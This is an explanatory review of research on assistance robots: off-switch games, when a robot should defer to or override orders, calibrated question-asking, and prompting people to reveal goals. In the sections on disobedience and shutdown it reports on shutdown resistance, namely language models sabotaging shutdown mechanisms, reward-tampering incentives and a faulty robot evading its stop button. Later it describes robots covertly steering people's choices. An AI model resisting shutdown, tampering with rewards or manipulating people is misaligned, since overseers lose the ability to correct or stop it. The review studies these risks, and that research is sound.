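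Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. Giving the person only part of the missing information may not help, however, and in some games the assistant has reason to defer less often to a better-informed person. The person can safely make the final decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. A robot that has noticed a damaged socket on the left device should therefore mention the damage when it proposes to fetch the left part.

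*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a robot in an assistance game never keeps running when a vigilant person would want it off. Two of them are that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, both of which are hard to meet in a busy workshop.

### The case for sometimes disobeying

Over many decisions, a robot can learn a person's preferences well enough to correct some of their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives the robot an order at every step. The robot may obey or choose another action. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, such as its speed and noise, and only the person knows the weights θ. The person's orders follow the Boltzmann model, so some of them are mistakes.

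The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues measure the result by the *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward the robot earns by not simply obeying:

$$A_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action at step } n) - R(\text{ordered action at step } n)\big].$$

A robot that has a correct model and uses the average of its belief about the weights provably does at least as well, on average, as a robot that always obeys. It can also be proved that such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The robot can end up choosing better than the person does because each order is a single noisy judgement, while the robot's estimate combines all of them.

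The simulated game had ten actions and ten features, with the weights and features drawn at random. The person had a β of 0.5 in the notation used here. A robot that used the single set of weights that best explained the orders earned more than an obedient robot. Its advantage grew toward the largest possible value, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were actually best. With a more erratic person, the robot eventually gained more but took longer, because it learned less from each order.

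These results show that strict obedience has a drawback, at least when the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues then tested what happens when that model is wrong.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Suppose the robot considers speed and weight but not noise when choosing a drill. It can choose a light, fast drill, a heavy, slow one, or a third that is exactly halfway between them on both features. If the person asks for the third because it is quiet, the robot can't find any weighting of the two features that makes it better than both of the others. It concludes that the request is a mistake and picks another drill.

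In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each order separately, whether the weights that best explain it would have led to the ordered action. If the robot's list of features is complete, nearly every order should pass. If too many fail, the robot obeys every order from then on. In simulation, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

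Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot most needs an off switch when its designers have made a mistake, but the proof that it will defer to the person assumes they haven't. In Carey's game, the robot's reward function has a sign error one time in ten. One action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another is always worth 1. The faulty robot values the first action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54 points, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about θ. If θ is 1, the person loses 50 points. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than all the other cases can add.

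Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The person's instruction is evidence about θ, but under the faulty reward function no value of θ makes stopping worthwhile. If the designers hard-wire the robot to stop on command, the person can earn 0.9 points on average.

The test for missing features would not catch every fault either. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the test and keeps doing the wrong thing.

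Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. Suppose the robot at the bench gives "left first" a probability of 0.99 because every job last week started with the left part, although today the two orders are equally likely. It calculates that fetching the left part is worth 9.75 points on average and that asking a person who never makes mistakes is worth 8.9, so it doesn't ask. With the correct probabilities, fetching the part is worth −2.5 on average and asking is worth 4. If the robot's prior gave "right first" a probability of zero, it would treat every veto as a mistake.

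An overconfident behaviour model also makes the robot act when it should ask, even if the prior is correct. After the person takes two steps left, a robot that assumes β = 2 has a belief of 0.98 that the person wants the left part, so it fetches that part without asking. If the person's β is really 0.5, the belief should be only 0.73. At that belief, fetching the part is worth 3.3 points and asking a faultless person is worth 6.3. The robot chooses between asking and acting based on its belief, so a belief that is too high leads to the same choice whether the error came from the prior or the behaviour model.

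A robot that overestimates β may also overestimate how reliable the person's vetoes are, which favours asking. This isn't enough to make the robot defer here, because asking carries a penalty. At a belief of 0.98, the robot prefers to act even when it assumes that the person never errs. If asking carried no penalty, the overestimate would be enough to make it defer.

Milli and colleagues found that, in their game, this error doesn't affect a robot that has no prior and uses the weights that best explain the orders. A wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the robot still chooses the same action. But a single best estimate contains no uncertainty, and in the off-switch game a robot without uncertainty has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

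### Limited judgement and incomparable options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, work out this last point for a robot that learns from a person's choices. The earlier *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treated an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive, and instead model a person who tries to pick the better option but misjudges the value of each by a random error.

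In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a person first compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much the person likes each amount. It then considers a new recipe and can cook it at once, keep to the best recipe it already knows, or let the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person makes errors, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences should never defer. An uncertain robot should defer only if the person is reliable enough. If messages carry a penalty, a certain robot should not defer even to a person who never makes errors.

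In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot saw the person make 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Three others, which kept a range of possible tastes, sometimes did, and the differences between them were small. These results confirm the theorem but are weak evidence about real people, because the simulated person followed the assumed model.

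The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give only a single prediction, such as neural networks. But a neural network can be trained to give probabilities, as AssistanceZero's does for each block of a house, so the objection applies only to models that discard uncertainty.

A later paper by the same group, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers options that the person can't rank. At the bench, one repair might be quicker and another might last longer. If the robot requires a choice, the person may choose the quick repair one day and the lasting one the next, which the robot would interpret as poor judgement.

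Suppose the robot estimates that the person is right only half the time and applies this estimate to the choice of part as well. At a belief of 0.7, it then calculates that deferring is worth only 0.25 points, compared with 3.7 for someone who is right 80% of the time, so it stops asking. Benavoli and colleagues would let the person say that neither option is better. The robot would then learn several measures of value, such as speed and durability, instead of combining them into one.

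### Deference as a calculation or as a rule

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it calculates that deferring serves the person better. This approach is attractive because the robot has no reason to bypass a veto it expects to be informative. It can also treat an expert differently from a toddler, and stops asking questions when they are no longer useful.

The robot's incentive to defer lasts only as long as it needs the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats where else the robot can get the information as a separate condition for deference, alongside how accurate its uncertainty is. The incentive also shrinks as the robot learns. That does no harm if the robot has learned the right goal, but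 a robot whose list of possible goals omits the true one can become just as confident in a wrong one.

Neth doubts that any proof can remove these worries. The off-switch result assumes a robot that maximises expected reward and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Designers may also want a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and it can be rational for such a robot to avoid information. Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees but hold for fewer real machines. Neth adds that designers made the robot uncertain because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

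The alternative is to make deference a fixed rule. Benavoli and colleagues propose *lexical priority*, in which the robot first compares actions by whether they obey a shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No task reward can then outweigh the instruction, whereas a large reward can outweigh a fixed penalty for disobeying. For example, a 20-point penalty would stop the robot from ignoring a veto to earn 10 points for a part, but not if it believed that obeying would lose it the 100 points for finishing the job.

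In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models from 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect an agent that only maximises expected reward to avoid shutdown. In its model, shutting down gives zero reward for ever, while tampering with the reward signal gives more than twice the largest normal reward at every later step. A robot that values what the person wants, rather than a signal, needn't have an incentive to tamper, but Carey's example shows that it can still ignore an instruction if its idea of what the person wants is wrong.

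A rule that forces the robot to stop can also fail. Carey's hard-wired robot has to stop when it receives the instruction, but a faulty one may avoid places where the person can give it. For example, it might leave the bench for the stores before the person looks up. If the robot is rewarded for accepting a shutdown, too large a reward makes it switch itself off even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified module that can override everything else, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

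A rule of always asking also loses points when the robot's model is good. If the robot's belief is 0.9 and the person is right 80% of the time, the rule loses 1.6 points per trip compared with acting. But if the robot reports 0.9 when the correct belief is 0.5, acting is worth −2.5 points and asking is worth 1.5, so the rule gains 4 points. Always asking is better on average if the robot makes errors of this size in more than about 29% of the cases where it reports 0.9.

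The robot's calculation can account for this doubt if the designers have anticipated the error and can estimate its probability. For example, if there is a 29% chance that the correct figure is 0.5, a reported 0.9 should be lowered to about 0.79, and at that belief asking and acting have the same expected value. The strongest reason for having a rule is that the calculation can't account for a sign error that nobody has noticed.

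A workbench robot's stop button, like the distance rule, should work whatever the robot believes about θ or β, because an unnecessary stop wastes a little time, while ignoring the button may injure someone. The button also lets the person redirect the robot when they can't do so through their movements because of how it interprets them, as with Lazarski and Fisac's literal robot. For choices such as which part to fetch, the robot can calculate whether to ask, but Milli and colleagues advise that it should lean toward obedience as long as its model of the person may be wrong.

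## Finding out the goal by asking or by prompting a revealing move

A robot that is unsure of the person's goal can wait for evidence, ask the person, or act in a way that makes the person's next move more revealing. Asking interrupts the person, while prompting a revealing move needs no talking but may use up one of the robot's moves or make the person choose sooner than they would have liked.

### What an answer is worth

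When the robot at the bench has a belief of 0.70 in "left first", its best option without asking is to fetch the tool that both repairs need, which is worth 4 points. If it asks which device comes first and gets a true answer, it always fetches the correct part, so asking is worth 9 points after the 1-point penalty for the question. With a truthful person, the robot should ask unless its belief is above 0.96 or the penalty is more than 6 points.

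People don't always give useful answers. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), robots ask a simulated person why a task went wrong. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The table applies these rates to the bench.

| What the robot does | Average points |
|---|---|
| Fetches the shared tool without asking | 4.0 |
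| Asks someone who is always right | 9.0 |
| Asks someone who is right 80%, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5% of the time | 6.9 |
| Asks someone who is right 80% and wrong 20% of the time | 5.2 |

After an unhelpful reply, the robot fetches the tool. Wrong replies are worse, because they can send the robot for the wrong part and they make every reply less convincing. In the last row, the robot gives "right first" a probability of only 0.63 after hearing "right", which is too low for it to fetch the right-hand part.

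*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) deals with corrections that may be factually wrong. The agent chooses between checking the facts itself and asking the speaker. A robot at the bench could inspect the left device to check a claim that it has a loose wire, but it couldn't learn which device the person wants that way.

### Asking only when the plans differ

Uncertainty about the goal is no reason to ask if the robot would do the same thing in any case. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, use this idea in a method called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning, or RCIP. At each decision, the robot goes through four steps:

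1. A prediction model gives each possible intent (here, each goal) a confidence score.
2. The robot keeps every intent whose score reaches a threshold λ.
3. It plans the best action for each intent it has kept. If several intents lead to the same action, it adds their scores together.
4. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. If several remain, it asks the person for their intent and acts on the answer. If none remains, it stops and the job fails.

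In one example, a robot has to put a carrot in one of several bins. If it is unsure whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", it doesn't ask, because the carrot goes in that bin either way. It does ask if another bin seems to be for orange things, because the carrot could then belong in either bin.

With λ = 0.2 and a belief of 0.70 in "left first", the robot at the bench keeps both goals and asks before it fetches a part. If both repairs begin with the same tool, it fetches that tool without asking. At a belief of 0.88, "right first" has a score of 0.12, which is below λ, so the robot drops that goal and fetches the left part.

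RCIP considers only actions that would be best if the goal were known. The shared tool is never best for a known goal, so RCIP cannot choose it as a compromise, even when the robot can make only one trip and nobody is there to answer a question.

### How 400 cases set the threshold

The predictor's scores may be badly wrong, so Lidard and colleagues choose λ by testing it on 400 calibration cases for which they know the person's intent. They try 2,000 values of λ with each of five temperatures, which make the predictor's scores sharper or flatter. For each combination of λ and temperature, they count the cases in which the correct action is missing from the robot's set.

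In the hallway test described below, the error budget was 15%, or 60 of 400 cases. A setting could stay under 60 misses by luck, so a statistical test approves it only if so few misses would be very unlikely with a true miss rate above 15%. The researchers allow a 1% chance (δ = 0.01) of approving any setting whose true rate is above 15%. If they tested only one setting, it could miss at most about 40 cases and still qualify. Testing several lowers that limit.

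The guarantee is therefore that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration cases, the correct action will be missing in at most 15% of new cases. For a job with several decisions, the researchers score the whole job by the step with the lowest confidence, so the 15% limit applies to the whole job rather than to each step.

The same procedure can limit how often the robot asks. If the limits on errors and questions are both tight, no setting passes, and the designer needs a better predictor or looser limits. Collecting the calibration data on the real robots took about eight hours.

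### What the questions bought

In the hallway test, a robot car and a simulated human driver start at opposite ends of an area with five hallways between them, each too narrow for two cars. The driver picks a hallway at random, and the robot can ask which one.

| Method | Runs that succeeded | Runs in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 27% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 58% |
| Never asking | 59% | 0% |

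KnowNo (2023) is an earlier method that uses conformal prediction. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the robot proceeds if its prediction set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. KnowNo adjusts only the threshold, while RCIP also adjusts the temperature. This second adjustment probably explains most of the difference between their results in this test, because the researchers gave both methods the same list of intents.

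RCIP asked in 27 of every 100 runs and succeeded in 27 more than a robot that never asked. KnowNo asked in another 31 runs and gained one more success. The extra questions are worthwhile only if a failed run is at least 31 times as bad as an interruption, which might be true of a collision but not of a short delay.

A better predictor reduces the need to ask. With a second predictor, RCIP succeeded in 87% of runs and asked in 4%. With a third, it succeeded in every run without asking.

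Results on real robots were much weaker. One arm sorted household objects into bins, using GPT-4V, a model that takes images and text, to guess the sorting rules from the bins' contents. With an error budget of 25%, RCIP succeeded in 76% of jobs but asked questions in 87% of them. KnowNo succeeded in 75% and asked in 98%, and the arm succeeded in 58% when it never asked. GPT-4V's predictions of people's sorting rules were so uncertain that choosing when to ask saved few questions.

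In another simulated test, a robot moved around a house with a person. RCIP succeeded in 86% of runs without asking, while the robot that never asked succeeded in 61%. It is unclear why RCIP did better, since both should have been acting on the predictor's top-ranked choice.

### What the guarantee assumes

The new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for how a conformal guarantee weakens when they don't. If the intended error rate is ε and there are *N* calibration cases, the guaranteed limit rises to

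$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2),$$

where *d* is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With 400 cases, an error rate of 15% and a *d* of only 0.05, the limit rises to almost 25%. A new colleague with different habits could easily cause a change of that size. The formula doesn't apply directly to RCIP, which uses a different statistical test, but RCIP relies on the same similarity between old and new cases.

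RCIP also treats every answer as the person's true intent. If 5% of answers were wrong and each wrong answer made a run fail, failures in the hallway test would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. In the sorting test, where the robot asked in 87% of jobs, they would rise by at least 4 percentage points. Lidard and colleagues further assume that the possible intents form a finite list and that the person can put theirs into words.

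RCIP's guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not how well the robot carries it out. In a test with two arms, RCIP chose correctly in 75% of cases, but the robot completed only 67% of a sample of 30.

### When the robot can't do what the person wants

Asking a person about their goal doesn't help if the robot can't achieve that goal. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) is probably the strongest successor to KnowNo and RCIP because its method can also recognise this case. The arm's controller proposes ten movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words, and another judges which results fit the instruction. The options always include "none of the above". Conformal prediction uses its scores to select a set of options, which determines what the robot does next.

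| What the set contains | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks a question in words |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to take over the controls, and learns from the correction |

The model that judges the options tends to be overconfident. Suppose someone says to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. The model rates them highly without accounting for the chance that the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list possible intents with a probability for each, then rate the options under each intent. They then add up the results, as the robot at the bench does when it predicts the person's next action.

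The method was calibrated on 80 cases, half with ambiguous instructions, with the aim of including the correct options 85% of the time. In one test, a real robot arm put a cup in one of two bins. Letting an uncalibrated model choose the movement raised success by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. For ambiguous instructions, calibrated questions added another 15 points, and learning from corrections added 15 more. Each kind of instruction had only 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is three more successful trials.

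People controlled the arm for 6% of the time steps in this task, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% with a method that asked for help when several copies of the controller disagreed. But the researchers counted each question as a single time step, and someone who has to stop work and think about what the robot means loses more time than that. The count also ignores the effort of watching, so it understates the burden of the method in which the person decides when to step in.

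### Choosing when to interrupt

The same question is more annoying if the robot asked another one a moment ago. BALI, the cooking system by Ghose and colleagues, accounts for this with a price of interruption, $C_q(t)$, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when

$$-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta) \;>\; C_q(t)\,\log n.$$

The left side is the *entropy* of the robot's belief, a measure of its uncertainty, and *n* is the number of candidate goals. Dividing both sides by log *n* scales the uncertainty to between 0 and 1. At the bench, the scaled uncertainty is 0.88 for a belief of 0.70, 0.47 for 0.90 and 0.14 for 0.98. If the threshold for asking falls from 1 to 0.4 over ten steps, the robot can ask again after two steps at a belief of 0.70 and after nine at 0.90, but never at 0.98.

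The robot chooses a question by calculating how much each possible answer would reduce the entropy of its estimate of the person's goal. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled distinguishes oatmeal from a parfait.

This rule doesn't consider whether the answer would change what the robot does. In the open-ended cooking test with the smaller language model, each question saved only about 0.4 extra steps. When the robot had all the recipes and many ways of making each, it asked 1.2 questions per meal to eliminate the last 0.12 extra steps, or about a tenth of a step per question. The answers raised the accuracy of its first guess from 68% to 95%, but it was already choosing useful actions almost every time. A check like RCIP's would probably have prevented most of these questions.

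*PACT* (2026) combines help and interruption in one score, the robot's accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. If each hallway run counts as one step, RCIP scores 0.68, a robot that never asks scores 0.59, and KnowNo scores 0.55. KnowNo comes last even though it fails less than a third as often as the robot that never asks. A fixed weighting of questions against errors can't be right for both a misplaced spoon and a ruined device. Questions also differ in how much they demand of people, as *Knowing When to Yield* points out, citing work by Cakmak and Thomaz. It is better to choose the weighting for each job, as in the bench example.

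### Critical decision points

Asking isn't always practical, because the person may be talking to someone else or have a disability that makes speaking difficult. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, from the group behind BALI, presents an alternative in which the robot guides the work toward *critical decision points*, states where people with different goals would make different next moves.

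To find them, the researchers measure how much the goals disagree about the person's next action:

$$M(s,H)=\sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(a\mid s,H),\,\bar\pi_j(a\mid s,H)\big).$$

Here *H* is the history of the job, and $\bar\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action for someone with goal *i*, averaged over many ways of pursuing it. *D* is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, such as total variation distance. A state is a critical decision point if *M* exceeds a chosen threshold.

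At the bench there is only one pair of goals. When the person is about to step toward a device, *M* is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 for someone with β = 2 and 0.24 for someone with β = 0.5. *M* is zero while the person walks to the toolbox, so a robot that watches two steps of that walk loses 6 points and learns nothing about the goal. If the robot instead brings the spare part to the middle of the bench, the person's next step is a choice between devices.

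The measure gives every pair of goals equal weight, whatever the robot believes. With 30 recipes there are 435 pairs. If the robot has narrowed the choice to two recipes, only one pair matters, but the other 434 can still make a state look informative.

### Looking ahead for a useful prompt

The cooking robot plans by searching a tree of possible futures in which it and the person take turns. It looks four moves ahead and follows only the five most likely actions at each point. It scores each branch, takes the first move of the best one, and searches again after the person moves.

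The score has two parts. *Generality* measures how often the robot's planned moves appear in the known ways of making all the recipes, so fetching a spoon scores higher than pouring tomato into a pan. The other part measures how much the branch would change the robot's belief about the goal. There are too many possible cooking histories to list every way of finishing, so the researchers trained a neural network on 300,000 action sequences to estimate that belief. They give the change in belief ten times the weight of generality. (Their printed formula adds generality to a cost that the robot minimises, which would favour the least general moves, so it is presumably missing a minus sign.)

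General moves are useful whichever goal the person has, and they also prompt the person to reveal that goal. In one example, the person is making either a salad or a stew, which share many vegetables. The robot finishes collecting the ingredients and leaves the bowl and pan alone. The person then has to put the kale in one or the other, which shows which dish they are making. Hindsight optimisation, by contrast, never gives up anything to get such a clue.

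### How well prompting worked

The researchers simulated 30 recipes, three times each. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if the robot made no mistakes.

| Method | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points without the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian delegation | 11.0 |

Bayesian delegation infers the most likely recipe and works toward it, without trying to prompt the person. The information-gain robot does look for moves that will change its belief, so seeking information can't be the only reason the new method does better. But the information-gain robot also favours moves that suit the most likely recipe, which is often wrong early in a meal. In a demonstration, it fetched an onion for a smoothie. Much of the new method's advantage therefore probably comes from doing generally useful work while it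 is unsure. The new method's two parts also did better together than either did alone.

The comparison with Bayesian delegation is somewhat unfair because that method was designed for partners who act at the same time, and the adapted version looked only two moves ahead.

The simulated people made no mistakes and kept the same goal throughout, and neither partner could wait or repeat an action. In a test on a real robot, one of the researchers played the person for two meals. The new method took one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the other methods took seven to ten extra steps. Unlike a typical cook, the researcher knew what the robot was trying to find out. Mistakes matter more at a critical decision point, because the robot relies heavily on the person's next move. If the person at the bench has β = 2, they step the wrong way there 12% of the time. After a wrong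 step, a robot that started undecided has a belief of 0.88 in the wrong goal.

Ghose and colleagues' tests of BALI allow a rough comparison between prompting and talking. A robot that knew the list of 30 recipes, used critical decision points and heard nothing from the person made 2.12 extra steps per meal. BALI made 0.12 when it had the same recipes, many ways of making each, and a loose spoken request at the start. When it could also ask questions, it made none. The opening request therefore accounted for almost all of the reduction and took the person very little effort. However, the simulated people always answered truthfully, and the count of extra steps excludes the time spent talking.

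### Paying to look, then offering a part

*Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) uses a POMDP planner to decide when more information is worth the penalty for gathering it. A worker builds one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter, and the robot brings missing parts from a storage area. Some parts fit both types and others fit only one. The robot loses 0.5 points each time it looks through the cameras, earns 2 for a well-chosen delivery, and loses 10 for a delivery made without enough information.

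With these rewards, the robot usually brings the common parts first and leaves the specific ones until it has seen more of what the worker does. In one run, the missing parts were a yellow one that fits both types, a green one for type A and a black one for type B. Nobody had programmed an order, but the robot brought the yellow part first, watched the worker, then brought the green one and left the black one in storage.

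If all the type-specific parts are missing, the robot can't tell the type by watching. It then brings one of them and sees whether the worker uses it. If not, it brings a part for the other type. Bringing a part works like asking a question, but a wrong guess takes a whole trip to correct.

The system runs on a physical robot, but the measurements here come from simulation. In 20 runs of the yellow-and-green scenario, the worker always finished the hotel, taking 344 seconds on average and spending 227 of them waiting for parts. Some of this wait was due to slow driving and searching, since the robot took 192 seconds to find and deliver parts. Even so, the worker could have named the hotel type in a few seconds at the start.

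The method works well with poor sensors. In separate tests with smaller hotels, the simulated worker consistently finished even when the robot's observations were very unreliable. This matters in a workshop, where a robot may misread a part as easily as it misreads a person.

### Rearranging the workspace

A designer can also arrange the workspace once, before the job starts, so that the person's movements help reveal the goal. If the spare parts for each device were at separate ends of the bench instead of in one toolbox, the person's first step would be evidence of the goal. With β = 2, that step would raise the robot's belief from 0.50 to 0.88 before the person had picked anything up.

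Tung and colleagues choose such layouts automatically. For each pair of objects, they calculate how far the evidence should favour the one the person wants, and subtract an allowance for joystick noise:

$$\text{slack} = m - z\,\sqrt{v}.$$

Here *m* is the expected value of the logarithm that compares the two goals, and *v* is its variance. The multiplier *z* depends on the permitted error and the number of objects. For an error of 5%, it is 1.64 with two objects and 2.45 with eight, because each extra object adds a chance of error. The search selects the layout that gives the worst pair the most slack.

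If the slack is positive for every pair, the robot identifies the correct object at least 95% of the time, assuming the person aims straight at one of the listed objects with random errors of a known size. The best layouts had positive slack for every pair in the five scenes with two to five objects, and the robot's final guess was right every time in simulation. In the scene with eight objects, the worst pair had a slack of −0.99, so the 95% guarantee did not apply. The improvement from 25% to 54% mentioned earlier for that scene is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 67% and 97% instead.

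The time to a confident guess fell from 7.7 to 5.1 seconds with three kitchen items but rose from 6.9 to 9.4 seconds in a desk scene.

The best layouts may slow the person down, because they break up groups of similar things that people tend to keep together, such as different teas. Someone who has to hunt for the black tea could lose more time than the robot saves. Tung and colleagues have shown the system on a real arm but have not yet tested the layouts in a user study. This conflict may not arise at the bench, where it is convenient to keep parts next to the device they fit.

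### Is the robot steering the person?

A person knows when a robot has asked them something, but may not notice a prompt. The work on critical decision points describes the effect of the robot's general moves as "effectively pushing them to take specific actions". The method doesn't depend on the person's consent, since it also works on people who are trying to hide their goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker robot shows itself so that the hider runs toward a critical decision point, then moves out of sight and watches where the hider goes next. In a test with real robots, with a researcher steering the hider, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 and 66 for two simpler strategies.

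At the bench, fetching the tool that both repairs need seems harmless. It may make the person choose between the repairs sooner, but it leaves both equally easy. The main drawback is for someone who hasn't decided yet and was using the steps common to both repairs as time to think.

A prompt that makes one goal easier is harder to defend because it can change the person's goal. If the hotel robot brings a part for type A to see which type the worker builds, a worker with no strong preference may build type A because the part is there. The robot would count this as evidence that the worker wanted type A all along. A planner that treats the goal as fixed can't represent the robot's influence on it, and its belief would look accurate afterwards because the worker did build type A. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing only prompts that leave every candidate goal about equally easy to reach,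 or by having the robot say why it has brought the part.

Questions can steer people too. "Left or right?" has no option for a person who wants to sweep the floor first. That person can at least answer "neither", but a robot using RCIP would have no plan for that answer because its list of intents is fixed.
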